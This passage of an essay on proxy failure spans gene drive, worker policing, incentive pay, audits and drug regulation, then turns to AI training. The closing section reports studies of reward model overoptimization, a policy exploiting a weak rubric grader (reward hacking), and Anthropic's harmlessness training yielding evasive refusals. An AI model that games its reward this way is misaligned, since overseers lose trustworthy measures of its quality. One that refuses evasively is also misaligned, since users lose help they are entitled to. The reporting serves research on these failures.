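Companies can exploit the same weakness. John and colleagues cite fast food that disrupts the signals between gut and brain, so that people keep eating food that doesn't serve their health. When the eater's proxy fails, the company's profit rises. Sacco attributes the mass production of "super-addictive" goods to treating whatever people buy as evidence of what benefits them.

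Economists have long had a similar debate about advertising. The *informative* view, which Becker defended with George Stigler in 1977, is that advertisements help consumers get what they want by telling them about products, without changing their tastes. The *persuasive* view is that advertisements can change what people want. John and colleagues count persuasive advertising as appropriation, along with *dark patterns*, which are digital interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

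That category seems too broad. An app that delivers unpredictable rewards to keep people scrolling may well exploit the way they learn from surprise. But a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel exploits customers' limited time and patience, and would work even on someone whose reward system was working normally.

Calling the company's goal "higher-level" is also questionable. A person's plans can govern what their taste receptors encounter because the receptors are part of the person. Customers aren't part of the company, and it has no authority to override their goals. The market doesn't settle the conflict either. A dieter who is glad to have found a diet drink and a compulsive eater who regrets every burger can bring in the same profit, so a company that looks only at its sales can't tell them apart.

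## How evolved and social systems contain proxy failure

Systems can resist the pressure towards proxy failure. Most people who try an addictive drug, for example, never become dependent on it. Some resistance comes from the resources it takes to fake a signal, and some from market selection. Animals, employers and governments also punish cheats, weaken rewards, hide their criteria or revise them.

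### Policing cheats

Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Other workers usually destroy these eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing. Relatedness helps to explain why. A worker's relatedness is 0.25 to a son of the queen, 0.375 to a full sister's son and 0.125 to a half-sister's son. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, nine in ten of the other workers are half-sisters, so a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.15. She therefore passes on more of her genes by helping to raise the queen's sons.

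Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, found comparable mechanisms at every level of life, from genes to partnerships between species. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both versions of a gene an equal chance of reaching the next generation, so a gene leaves more copies by helping the whole organism reproduce. Some genes bypass this by killing sex cells that lack them. Such a gene might reach 90% of a carrier's offspring instead of 50%. While rare, it could spread even if carriers had up to 44% fewer offspring. Most of the carrier's other genes then reach fewer offspring and gain nothing in return, so a mutation that restores fair meiosis can also spread.

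Bodies also have defences against cells that multiply at the expense of the rest. Many damaged cells kill themselves before they can become cancerous. Elephants have several copies of TP53, a gene that helps trigger this response, and their cells die more readily after DNA damage than human cells do. This may be why elephants are less likely than humans to die of cancer, despite being much larger.

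Some of the best evidence for enforcement comes from comparing related species. Among social insects, fewer workers develop active ovaries in species that remove worker-laid eggs more effectively. Enforcement can also evolve quickly. American fruit flies took less than 40 years to evolve a way of silencing the P element, a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome and can make flies sterile. In Samoa, *Wolbachia* bacteria had left a butterfly population with about one male for every hundred females. In 2007 Sylvain Charlat and colleagues reported that the butterflies had evolved resistance and returned to a nearly equal sex ratio within about ten generations.

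Enforcement breaks down when the enforcers can't recognise the cheat, or when stopping it does them more harm than good. Some honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, and their descendants can destroy whole colonies. A contagious facial tumour spreads among Tasmanian devils because the animals are too genetically similar for their immune systems to reject each other's cells. Even where enforcement works, some cheats remain. Self-copying DNA, one such cheat, makes up about half of the human genome.

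Ågren and colleagues warn that successful enforcement is easy to miss. For example, some hybrids of two monkeyflower species have no working pollen because they lack the genes that normally suppress a selfish gene. Biologists may therefore underestimate enforcement, but they also need experiments like these before they credit it with preventing conflict.

### Weaker rewards

An employer can reduce the pressure on a proxy by paying less for it. In 2002 the economist George Baker worked out how much less. In Baker's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. Let the vector *f* list how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the goal, and let *g* list how much it adds to the measure. If the employer pays a bonus of *b* per unit of the measure and the cost of effort on each task is half its square, the worker's best choice is an effort of *b* × *g*. This produces a value of *b*(*f*·*g*)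 at a cost of *b*²|*g*|²/2. Without noise in the measure, the difference is greatest when

*b* = *f*·*g* / |*g*|² = (|*f*| / |*g*|) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If they have the same length, the best rate is simply cos θ. It is 1 when the measure matches the goal perfectly, 0.5 at an angle of 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, rewarding the measure does harm, as in Hanoi once people were breeding rats for their tails. Noise lowers the best rate further if workers dislike risk.

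Suppose a unit of effort on selling adds 1 to the measure and 0.5 to the goal, while a unit on customer care adds nothing to the measure and 0.87 to the goal. The angle between the measure and the goal is then 60 degrees, and a worker whose bonus depends on the measure spends no effort on customer care.

| Bonus rate | Effort on selling | Value produced | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
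| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.094 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Halving the rate is the best the employer can do with this measure, but the net gain is only a quarter of the 0.5 possible with a perfect measure. A weaker bonus reduces wasted effort, but it doesn't get anyone to look after customers.

The worker in Baker's model does nothing without a bonus, but real workers often do a reasonable job for a fixed salary, which strengthens the case for weak incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, show that a fixed wage can be best even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. A bonus for one task can draw effort away from unmeasured tasks, as happened when the imaginary teacher's pay depended on marks.

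This remedy assumes that the employer knows the angle and that it stays the same. If workers discover a new way to raise the measure, last year's bonus may be too high. The remedy also requires a reward that the employer can reduce, which rules out all-or-nothing rewards such as a job offer. Competition can also push bonuses up, as in a 2016 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which firms competing for talented staff keep strengthening their bonuses at the expense of cooperation and long-term investment.

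### Hidden and unpredictable criteria

Agents find it harder to game criteria they don't know. But in a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, David Haig points out that vague criteria make it easier for the judge to be corrupt. A teacher who grades essays on overall impression can reward originality, but can also favour certain students. Publishing a detailed marking scheme makes favouritism harder, but also makes it easier for students to write to the scheme. Haig expects the balance between these risks to keep shifting as each side finds new ways to game supposedly fair procedures.

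Random audits partly avoid this trade-off, because the rule can be public while the choice of whom to check stays secret. Suppose inspectors can visit 10 of 100 firms, each of which gains $100 by cheating. If the firms know which ten the inspectors will visit, the other ninety can cheat safely. If the inspectors choose at random and the penalty is $1,500, the expected loss from cheating is $150, so every firm does better to comply. If the penalty is $500, the expected loss is only $50 and random visits deter nobody. The inspectors would then do better to announce the ten firms in advance, because at least those ten would comply.

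An employer can also leave workers uncertain about which task will be rewarded. Suppose a worker has ten hours for two tasks, and the employer will toss a coin afterwards and pay $10 an hour for only one of them. Five hours on each guarantees $50, while ten hours on one brings either $100 or nothing. A worker who dislikes risk will divide the time evenly, but one who doesn't mind risk has no reason to.

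Field experiments support the use of audits, though not all of them test unpredictability. Benjamin Olken's 2007 study covered more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. In some villages, officials announced that auditors would definitely inspect the project, when the usual chance was about 4%. The share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points, but more of the project leaders' relatives got jobs on the roads. The result shows that audits deter theft and may divert some of it into forms that are harder to punish. Because these audits were certain, the study didn't test whether surprise helps.

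Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Mushfiq Mobarak tested the effect of surprise more directly in Chile, where vendors were selling hake during a seasonal ban. They varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited, and sent mystery shoppers to try to buy the fish. Inspections on a predictable schedule were less effective. Very frequent inspections were also less effective, because vendors learned how inspectors worked and found ways around them. Unpredictability therefore wears off if agents can observe the regulator often enough.

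### Several goals and several measures

In another commentary, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that the best protection is a diverse and changing set of proxies. The brain, for example, has separate circuits for eating, drinking and mating. Each of these goals is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, and balancing them serves fitness better than letting one dominate. On this view, addiction occurs when the brain gets stuck on a single goal.

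Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extend the argument to groups. If everyone in a population always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, a newcomer who always plays paper will take over, followed by one who always plays scissors, and then one who plays rock again. In more complex games, a varied population favours strategies that work against many opponents. They also cite evidence that groups solve problems better when members first work alone and then combine their ideas. This is good evidence that diversity helps people find solutions, but only indirect evidence that it stops agents from exploiting a measure.

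An average of several measures can track a goal more closely than any one of them does. If four measures each have a correlation of 0.6 with the goal and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.83. But this advantage depends on the errors being independent, and agents have a reason to look for ways to raise all four at once. For example, a teacher who leaks the questions can raise scores on any number of tests.

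The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit agree that one measure is not enough but doubt that regulators need to keep changing measures. Their example is animal welfare science, which began in the late 1970s. Researchers wanted the field to look rigorous, so they relied on signs of stress that seemed objective, such as heart rate and hormone levels. An animal with low stress may still be bored or joyless, and Browning and Veit partly blame the focus on stress for the long neglect of positive experiences. They expect a few carefully chosen measures, each causally linked to a different aspect of welfare, to end the treadmill.

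Their history shows that stress was an incomplete measure, a problem that adding measures can fix. It doesn't show that farms or researchers learned to exploit that measure, so it can't show that a fixed set of measures would remain reliable if they did. A better test would be to pay farms according to the new measures for several years, then compare the results with an independent assessment of the animals.

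Research on pay suggests that adding measures has drawbacks. As Corts (2007) explains, a firm that measures only sales can't steer a worker's effort between selling and customer care. But if the measures are noisy and workers dislike risk, basing each worker's pay on fewer of them has advantages. A regulator also has to combine the measures to choose between two candidates. The formula then becomes a single proxy, which agents can try to exploit.

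### Shared goals

Agents who want what the regulator wants have less reason to game the proxy. The psychologist Bruce Burns suggests that rat tails might have worked reasonably well as a proxy if Hanoi's residents had cared as much as the officials about getting rid of rats. Closer agreement about the goal may therefore matter more than a better measure. John and colleagues add that employees who believe in an organisation's purpose may watch for unexpected ways its measures could fail.

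People's willingness to cheat may depend on how a regulator treats them. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and colleagues found in 2010 that participants misreported a coin toss for money when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when they were clear and fair. Rewards and penalties can also weaken an existing sense of duty. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because parents had come to see it as a price.

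Employers can try to select people who already care about the goal. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) models managers who respond to strong incentives by putting too many resources into whatever is easy to measure, and finds that choosing the right manager reduces the problem. Larger bonuses for the poorly measured work would only encourage more gaming. But employers can't observe motivation directly, and applicants can learn to sound committed. Even people who sincerely share the goal can make mistakes, as when teachers who care deeply about learning overestimate what a test measures.

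### Revising the rules

If agents will eventually find a weakness in any proxy, a regulator can plan to keep correcting the proxy. John and colleagues see drug regulation as a successful example. An American law of 1906 banned false labels on medicines. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a man who sold a fake cancer cure, because the law covered false statements about ingredients but not about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the law the following year. After a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. From 1962 they also had to show that it worked.

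This has all the features of a treadmill, but each round brought the requirements closer to what patients need. Medicines are much safer than when people sold arsenic as a cure-all, although advances in chemistry and medicine must account for some of the improvement. But regulators usually revise requirements after the harm is done. Revision worked here partly because poisonings are visible and easy to trace. Where failure is gradual or hard to attribute, as with a slow decline in teaching, regulators may not know they need to revise anything.

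Social media companies could revise their proxies too. They commonly rank posts by the attention they attract, and threatening material attracts a lot. In another commentary, Claire Robertson and colleagues propose giving more weight to what users say they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this idea on Twitter in an experiment published in 2025. The platform's algorithm showed more angry and hostile posts than a chronological feed did, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by stated preference reduced the hostility but risked showing people more posts they already agreed with.

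Nobody in the experiment was yet writing posts to score well on stated preference, so the measure may not stay accurate. A company may also have little reason to switch to it, because it earns money from attention whether or not users are glad they stayed.

### What corrects the regulator?

John and colleagues propose that, across systems, proxy failure can be contained only if the regulator itself faces selection or some other pressure to do well. Where the regulator faces little such pressure, as in some public institutions, they expect proxy failure to persist.

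| Regulator | What its own success depends on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee workers | Passing on their genes through relatives | Policing evolved |
| American drug regulators | How Congress and the public react to visible harm | Requirements became stricter |
| Princeton | Attracting students and helping graduates find jobs | It abandoned stricter grading |
| Peahens in runaway selection | Having sons that other peahens choose | The preference for long tails persists |
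| Social media companies | Revenue from users' attention | Attention remains the usual target |

All five regulators are under pressure, but the pressure improves the proxy only in the first two cases. Princeton and the peahens do badly if they abandon a poor proxy while others still use it, and social media companies profit from their poor proxies. Competition between firms for staff has the same effect in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Pressure on the regulator therefore helps only if it depends on the goal rather than the proxy.

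Such pressure isn't always necessary either. Norway's government faced no obvious threat over how it counted publications, yet its formula seems to have kept working. Careful design can be enough when agents don't find a way around it.

Whoever corrects the regulator usually relies on a proxy too. Voters may judge a government by waiting times, and a board may judge managers by profit. Haig argues that natural selection is different because fitness isn't a proxy for anything, and the criteria for selection are hard to identify beforehand. That makes natural selection difficult to game, but it doesn't guarantee that a species will survive.

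## Whether the theory explains or only compares

The theory uses the same four terms, goal, proxy, regulator and agent, to describe three very different cases: an embryo that releases more hormone, a person addicted to cocaine and a salesperson who keeps calls short. The terms are defined so broadly that fitting all three cases does little to show that one process produces them. The cases may share only what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. Games, for example, resemble one another in overlapping ways but have no single feature in common.

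### What a shared explanation would need

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that a theory explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. The patterns have to be strict, because one that fits any outcome explains nothing. Other philosophers, such as Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, hold that explaining something means showing which parts and activities produce it. Mary Hesse, who wrote about scientific analogies in the 1960s, was most interested in the features of two systems that nobody has compared yet, because an analogy can predict these.

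A weight bouncing on a spring and a current alternating in a simple circuit have no parts in common, but they obey the same equation. This is much more than a resemblance, because anyone who can calculate how fast the weight bounces can also calculate how fast the current alternates.

By these standards, a single theory of proxy failure should identify the same causal steps in every case, let researchers use a result from one field to predict something new in another, and rule some cases out.

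### Selection by consequences

John and colleagues find the shared steps in an idea from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who compared learning with evolution in 1981. Natural selection makes traits that have led to reproduction more common, and reinforcement does the same for behaviours that have led to reward. Skinner called both "selection by consequences". John and colleagues adopt this parallel but not the rest of Skinner's behaviourism.

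The steps are the same for each proxy. There are several ways to produce the proxy, the feedback each way receives depends on how much it produces, and the more productive ways become more common. In embryos, mutation supplies the variety and inheritance preserves it. In addiction, changes in synapses preserve it. Sales staff try things out, remember what worked and copy their colleagues.

The theory identifies a shared causal structure, but a very abstract one, more a template for mechanisms than a mechanism. Researchers can use it to look for variety, feedback and some means of retention, but they still have to find out what these are in their own field and how fast they work.

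Jonathan Bartlett objects that the template conflates human planning with natural selection, which he considers opposites. A person can choose a step because of what it will lead to later, but natural selection can favour a trait only for its present effects.

The difference between planning and natural selection affects which exploits a system will find. Suppose an exploit needs two changes. Either one alone lowers the payoff by 1, but both together raise it by 5. A planner can accept the first loss to get the gain, whereas natural selection tends to remove the first change before the second arrives. A rat farm in Hanoi was an exploit of this kind because it earned nothing until the first litter had grown tails worth cutting.

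Bartlett's objection doesn't count against the comparison between evolution and habit, because neither evolution nor reinforcement involves foresight. But it does show that the theory needs to add foresight as a variable. Exploits that take several unrewarded steps should be far more common when the agents being regulated can plan than when they change only through mutation or habit.

### Who decides what the goal is?

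Peahens and brain circuits don't state their goals, so John and colleagues justify attributing goals to them by appealing to *teleonomy*. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the term in 1958, and Ernst Mayr developed it. A teleonomic description treats a system as if it had a purpose, because this is an efficient way to account for what the system does, without implying that the purpose exists in anyone's mind.

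Usefulness is a loose standard, and Bartlett warns that it lets investigators assign whatever purpose suits them. He recommends a criterion from Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, who count a process as goal-directed if it takes energy and helps maintain the system that carries it out. A mother's screening of embryos doesn't clearly meet this criterion, since it serves her offspring more than it maintains her own body. A company's pursuit of profit meets it more easily. Bartlett says only that the criterion identifies some goals. Applying it strictly would probably exclude several of the theory's main examples.

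The philosopher Tuomas Pernu thinks a theory meant to cover things without intentions should not use the vocabulary of goals and agents. In his commentary, he proposes starting from adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with controlling systems whose behaviour is uncertain or changing. A controller acts on a target and receives a signal about the target's state. Proxy failure occurs when the target is adaptive too, and changes in response to the controller until the signal no longer carries the information needed to control it.

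This description leaves open which of the two systems is in charge. To call an outcome a failure, someone has to judge it by the goals of one of them, or of a larger system that contains both. An addiction is a failure when judged by the person's long-term plans, even though the dopamine system is working as it should.

Pernu's version has the advantage of making the two-way adjustment essential. This clearly excludes the Australian beer bottle, since bottles don't adjust to beetles. But Pernu also suspects that such coupled adaptation occurs in all natural processes, and a theory that applies everywhere can't predict where proxies will hold up. He admits that what "adaptive" should mean is an open question. An engineer's controller adapts by adjusting the values of a fixed set of parameters, whereas in biology an adaptation is a trait that evolved because of its advantages.

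Once someone names a goal, whether the proxy has drifted from it is a matter of fact, so the dependence on a point of view is less damaging than it sounds. The dependence becomes a problem when researchers choose the goal after seeing the results, because almost any behaviour fails some goal. They can avoid this by fixing the goal beforehand and measuring it separately from the proxy. Measuring it separately may be hard, since John and colleagues write that the only physical traces goals leave are proxies. A test of one proxy therefore usually relies on another that nobody has yet rewarded.

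### Goals that no measure could capture

The social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols instead argues that no measure could translate goals such as liberty, justice and sanctity, so it makes little sense to say that a particular measure of them failed. Other goals are easy to check, and some rules settle by definition whether a goal has been met. Checkmate, for example, is what winning at chess means, rather than evidence of having won.

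He reads the Hanoi story this way. The French wanted to build a new France in Asia, and their sewers in a tropical city were an ideal home for rats. In his view, the aim was impossible, and counting rats was a small part of an exploitative project. He adds that institutions can survive for centuries on an illusion of success. Churches, for example, outlast most companies even though religious rites don't reliably make people holy.

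This is a serious objection to the idea that excessive proxy failure eventually destroys a system. The objection explains less about why measures change. The impossibility of a French Hanoi can't explain why tailless rats appeared only after officials began paying for tails.

The two explanations make different predictions. If an abstract goal is the problem, the measure should be poor from the start, and raising the reward should make little difference. If feedback is the problem, a measure that was once informative should become less so, and sooner where people have more to gain. Both can be true of the same institution. A university may never have agreed on what good research is, and its citation counts may also have become less informative.

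### What the theory rules out

Bruce Burns's commentary offers a helpful contrast in the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This proxy can mislead, for instance after heavy news coverage of a rare event, but it doesn't seem to get worse with use. Burns suggests that this is because a person's memory has no aims that conflict with the person's own.

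The theory can accommodate this case, but a mere family resemblance could not. The heuristic operates in a complex world, but no feedback makes memory produce misleading examples, so the theory predicts no steady decline.

In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues made the boundary clearer by separating closed failure, which needs feedback, from open failure, which doesn't. This limits the theory and so makes it more informative. But they also refuse to call any single goal correct, which partly undoes this gain, because a practice can move across the boundary when the goal changes, as psychological tests did.

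Another difficulty is that the theory predicts a pressure, which other forces may cancel, so a proxy that doesn't fail need not refute it. A book resting on a table doesn't refute gravity either, but physicists can calculate the force of gravity on the book and the opposing force from the table, which nobody can yet do for the forces on a proxy.

### A simulated profession

John and colleagues know of no formal model of the common mechanism. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) is the fullest attempt to model part of it. It simulates 100 people who compete on an imperfect measure of something they all value.

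The simulation joins two earlier kinds of model. Economists had modelled people who divide their effort between what earns a reward and what they care about, but had left out cultural evolution. In 2016, Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled how research methods spread. In their model, less rigorous laboratories publish more and so train more successors, and methods get steadily worse even though nobody changes them to get ahead. Their model left out researchers who care about good science.

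Braganza represents each person's way of working as a direction. Let γ be the angle between the proxy and the goal, and θ the angle between a person's practice and the proxy. An effort of *e* then produces:

- a proxy score of *e* × cos θ
- a contribution to the goal of *e* × cos(γ − θ)

At γ = 45°, work aimed only at the proxy still advances the goal somewhat. At 90° it doesn't advance the goal at all, and above 90° it sets the goal back.

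In each round, people choose how hard to work. They gain satisfaction from contributing to the goal, weighted by *g*, and gain or lose depending on whether their score is above the line that separates winners from losers. Effort *e* subtracts *e*²/*t* from the total, where *t* is talent. Losers risk removal, and a newcomer replaces each one removed, copying a random winner's practice with small errors.

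If people don't care about the goal, practices evolve all the way to the proxy. If they care moderately (*g* = 1), practices stop partway, even after 10,000 rounds. The reason is easiest to see without the rewards of winning. With *g* = 1, *t* = 10 and γ = 45°, the best effort is then 5 × cos(γ − θ).

| Practice | Effort | Contribution to goal | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the goal (θ = 45°) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
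| Halfway (θ = 22.5°) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Aimed at the proxy (θ = 0°) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

People who work only for the proxy find their work less worthwhile and put less into it, so those who work partly for the proxy and partly for the goal score highest. The rewards of winning shift the best balance closer to the proxy, but not all the way.

Braganza calls the result *lock-in*. Everyone values the goal and knows how little they contribute to it, yet the profession doesn't change. A better proxy or a stronger attachment to the goal improves the outcome. Letting people choose their practices as well as their effort also improves it, and roughly doubles the final angle between practice and proxy.

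Braganza chose the values of γ and *g* rather than estimating them from data, so the simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that any real profession works this way. The simulation also reproduces some findings from experiments on contests, such as effort that peaks at moderate levels of competition. But those patterns disappear when Braganza changes an assumption about how people experience winning and losing, so we can learn little about proxies from them.

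The model's geometry also makes it easy to compromise between the proxy and the goal. Turning a practice from 0° to 10° lowers the proxy score by only 1.5% and raises the contribution to the goal by 16%. In a profession where every small gain in rigour meant losing a substantial share of output, a moderate attachment to the goal might not be enough to stop the slide towards the proxy.

This isn't the missing general model either. Nobody in it revises the measure, so a treadmill can escalate but can't produce new proxies. *g*, which matters most in the model, has no obvious counterpart in an embryo or a pattern of neural activity.

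### Has the system settled yet?

Economists and biologists often analyse a model at equilibrium, where no one gains by changing what they do. There, any divergence between proxy and goal has already gone as far as it will. Biologists who assume that selection has had time to remove misleading signals conclude that the surviving ones must be mostly honest. John and colleagues suspect that many systems never reach equilibrium, and that equilibrium models may miss the most interesting behaviour.

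The time scale matters in Braganza's simulation. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) compares results after 100 and 10,000 rounds in an earlier version of the simulation, with the same settings. After 100 rounds, tougher competition served the goal until about 40% of people were losing, but after 10,000 rounds the best level was about 20%. Someone who studied only the early period would therefore recommend too much competition for the long run.

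But the theory can fit either result if it allows that a system hasn't settled, because one can say that an honest signal has reached equilibrium and a misleading one hasn't yet. To avoid this, researchers need to measure how quickly agents find new exploits and how quickly regulators respond. These rates are close to the ones Keith Harris proposed for comparing models of animal signals.

### Predictions that crossed between fields

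Smaldino and McElreath's model is a good example of successful borrowing between disciplines. It applies the biological idea of selection to research methods, and predicts that they could deteriorate even if researchers are neither dishonest nor calculating. Its prediction that methods would become as bad as possible looks too strong. Braganza notes that a partial decline better fits the evidence on sample sizes that Smaldino and McElreath published with the model.

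Neuroscience has also borrowed from computer science. Redish based a model of addiction on a learning rule devised for machines. The model's prediction about blocking failed in rats given cocaine, but the comparison had still produced a specific prediction that experimenters could test and find wrong.

In both cases, one field borrowed a specific model from another years before John and colleagues' synthesis. These cases show that the similarities between fields can be productive, but not that the general theory adds anything to the narrower ones.

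One of the theory's own claims could help test whether it explains proxy failure or only compares cases of it. John and colleagues hold that the pressure on a proxy grows with what agents stand to gain or lose, an observation that comes largely from studies of human institutions. In the simplest models of animal signalling, however, if a mating is worth twice as much, females can demand twice the signal, and it stays as informative as before. Biologists could compare related species in which a few males father most of the young with species in which most males breed, and measure how closely ornaments track health in each. A weaker link in the first group, where the stakes are higher, would favour the theory of proxy failure. To make the test fair, they would have to say beforehand which limits on signals and which defences by females could hide the effect.

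## Chains of proxies in AI training

Companies that build chatbots pass their aims down a chain of proxies, much as the company in the earlier example managed its salespeople through revenue and phone calls. They start with a language model that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous collection of writing. The model can produce a careful answer or an insult, depending on the text before it, so developers train it further to behave as they intend. Because nobody can write that intention as a formula, developers translate it step by step into something a training algorithm can use.

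In the table, the *policy* is the model whose behaviour the developers want to shape. A *reward model* is a separate model that predicts which responses graders would prefer.

| Step | Regulator | Agent | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers write principles or a scoring rubric | The company, which approves the text | The people who draft it | Whatever nobody thought of or could put into words |
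| People or AI graders judge responses | Developers, who choose and instruct the graders | The graders | Qualities that graders overlook |
| A reward model learns to predict the judgments | The training process, which penalises wrong predictions | The reward model | Rare cases and unfamiliar kinds of response |
| Training makes high-scoring responses more common | The reward model and the training algorithm | The policy | Anything that doesn't affect the score |
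| Developers test the policy | Developers, who decide which version to keep | Versions of the policy | Behaviour outside the tests |

A gap in a written principle begins as an open failure, because writing the principle down doesn't make it worse. The failure becomes closed when training rewards responses that exploit the gap.

### From human feedback to a constitution

The standard method in the early 2020s was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on tens of thousands of these comparisons. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often.

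Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced some of the people with an AI grader. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wanted a short, readable list of principles to determine what counted as harmless. Their method had four steps:

1. They wrote 16 principles. One asks which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
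2. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers using randomly chosen principles and rewrote them. Bai and colleagues trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
3. The new model produced two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, most of them written by another model to draw out harmful behaviour. An AI grader compared each pair using a random principle.
4. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, together with 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, and then trained the policy against it.

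People who compared the finished models rated this policy less harmful than equally helpful policies trained only on human feedback. But too much training made it overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, although they judged this by reading samples.

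An error can pass down the chain from one proxy to the next. In earlier work, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmless of two responses. "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless, so workers often favoured it, the reward model gave it high scores and the policy became evasive. For the 2022 comparisons, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a response that explained its objections when both were equally harmless, but the reward model for their human-feedback policy still came from the old judgments. The policy's harmlessness ratings under the new instructions fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive.

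### Pushing too hard on a reward model

Human judgments are expensive, which makes it hard to measure how far a policy drifts from them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and treated the gold model's score as the true score.

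The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the smaller reward model picks one. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the selected responses have moved from the policy's usual ones. For best-of-n, *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues found that the true score *R* followed these curves:

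- best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger β makes the true score peak earlier and lower. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-n gives these results:

| Responses to choose from | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
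| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

With these values, the response that the reward model scores highest out of 60,000 is worse than the one it scores highest out of 10. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to 1,000 responses, then found that it held up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Unexpectedly, a larger policy didn't overoptimise more. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping training early.

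The decline also helps identify the kind of failure. In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, with the bell curves assumed in the earlier calculation for companies, the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, so either the noise was of a different kind or another form of Goodhart's law was involved.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Developers still lack a similarly clear formula for how the amount of data affects overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied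 the number of comparisons without finding one.

### Rubrics as rewards

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer directly. For open-ended questions, developers increasingly use rubrics, which list separate criteria for each prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that also supplement automatic checks, for instance by penalising faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

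An AI grader decides whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric, and the reward is the share of the total points that the response earns. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the correct diagnosis, 3 for listing side effects and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor. A response that omits only the side effects scores 0.7. If it adds a list with two mistakes and the grader checks only that a list is there, the score rises to 1.

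In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader. Three more capable reference models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three reference models rejected.

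| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied a claim, or merely touched on the right topic. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy was triggering more of the same errors, not new kinds. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving.

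Better grading didn't fill the gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

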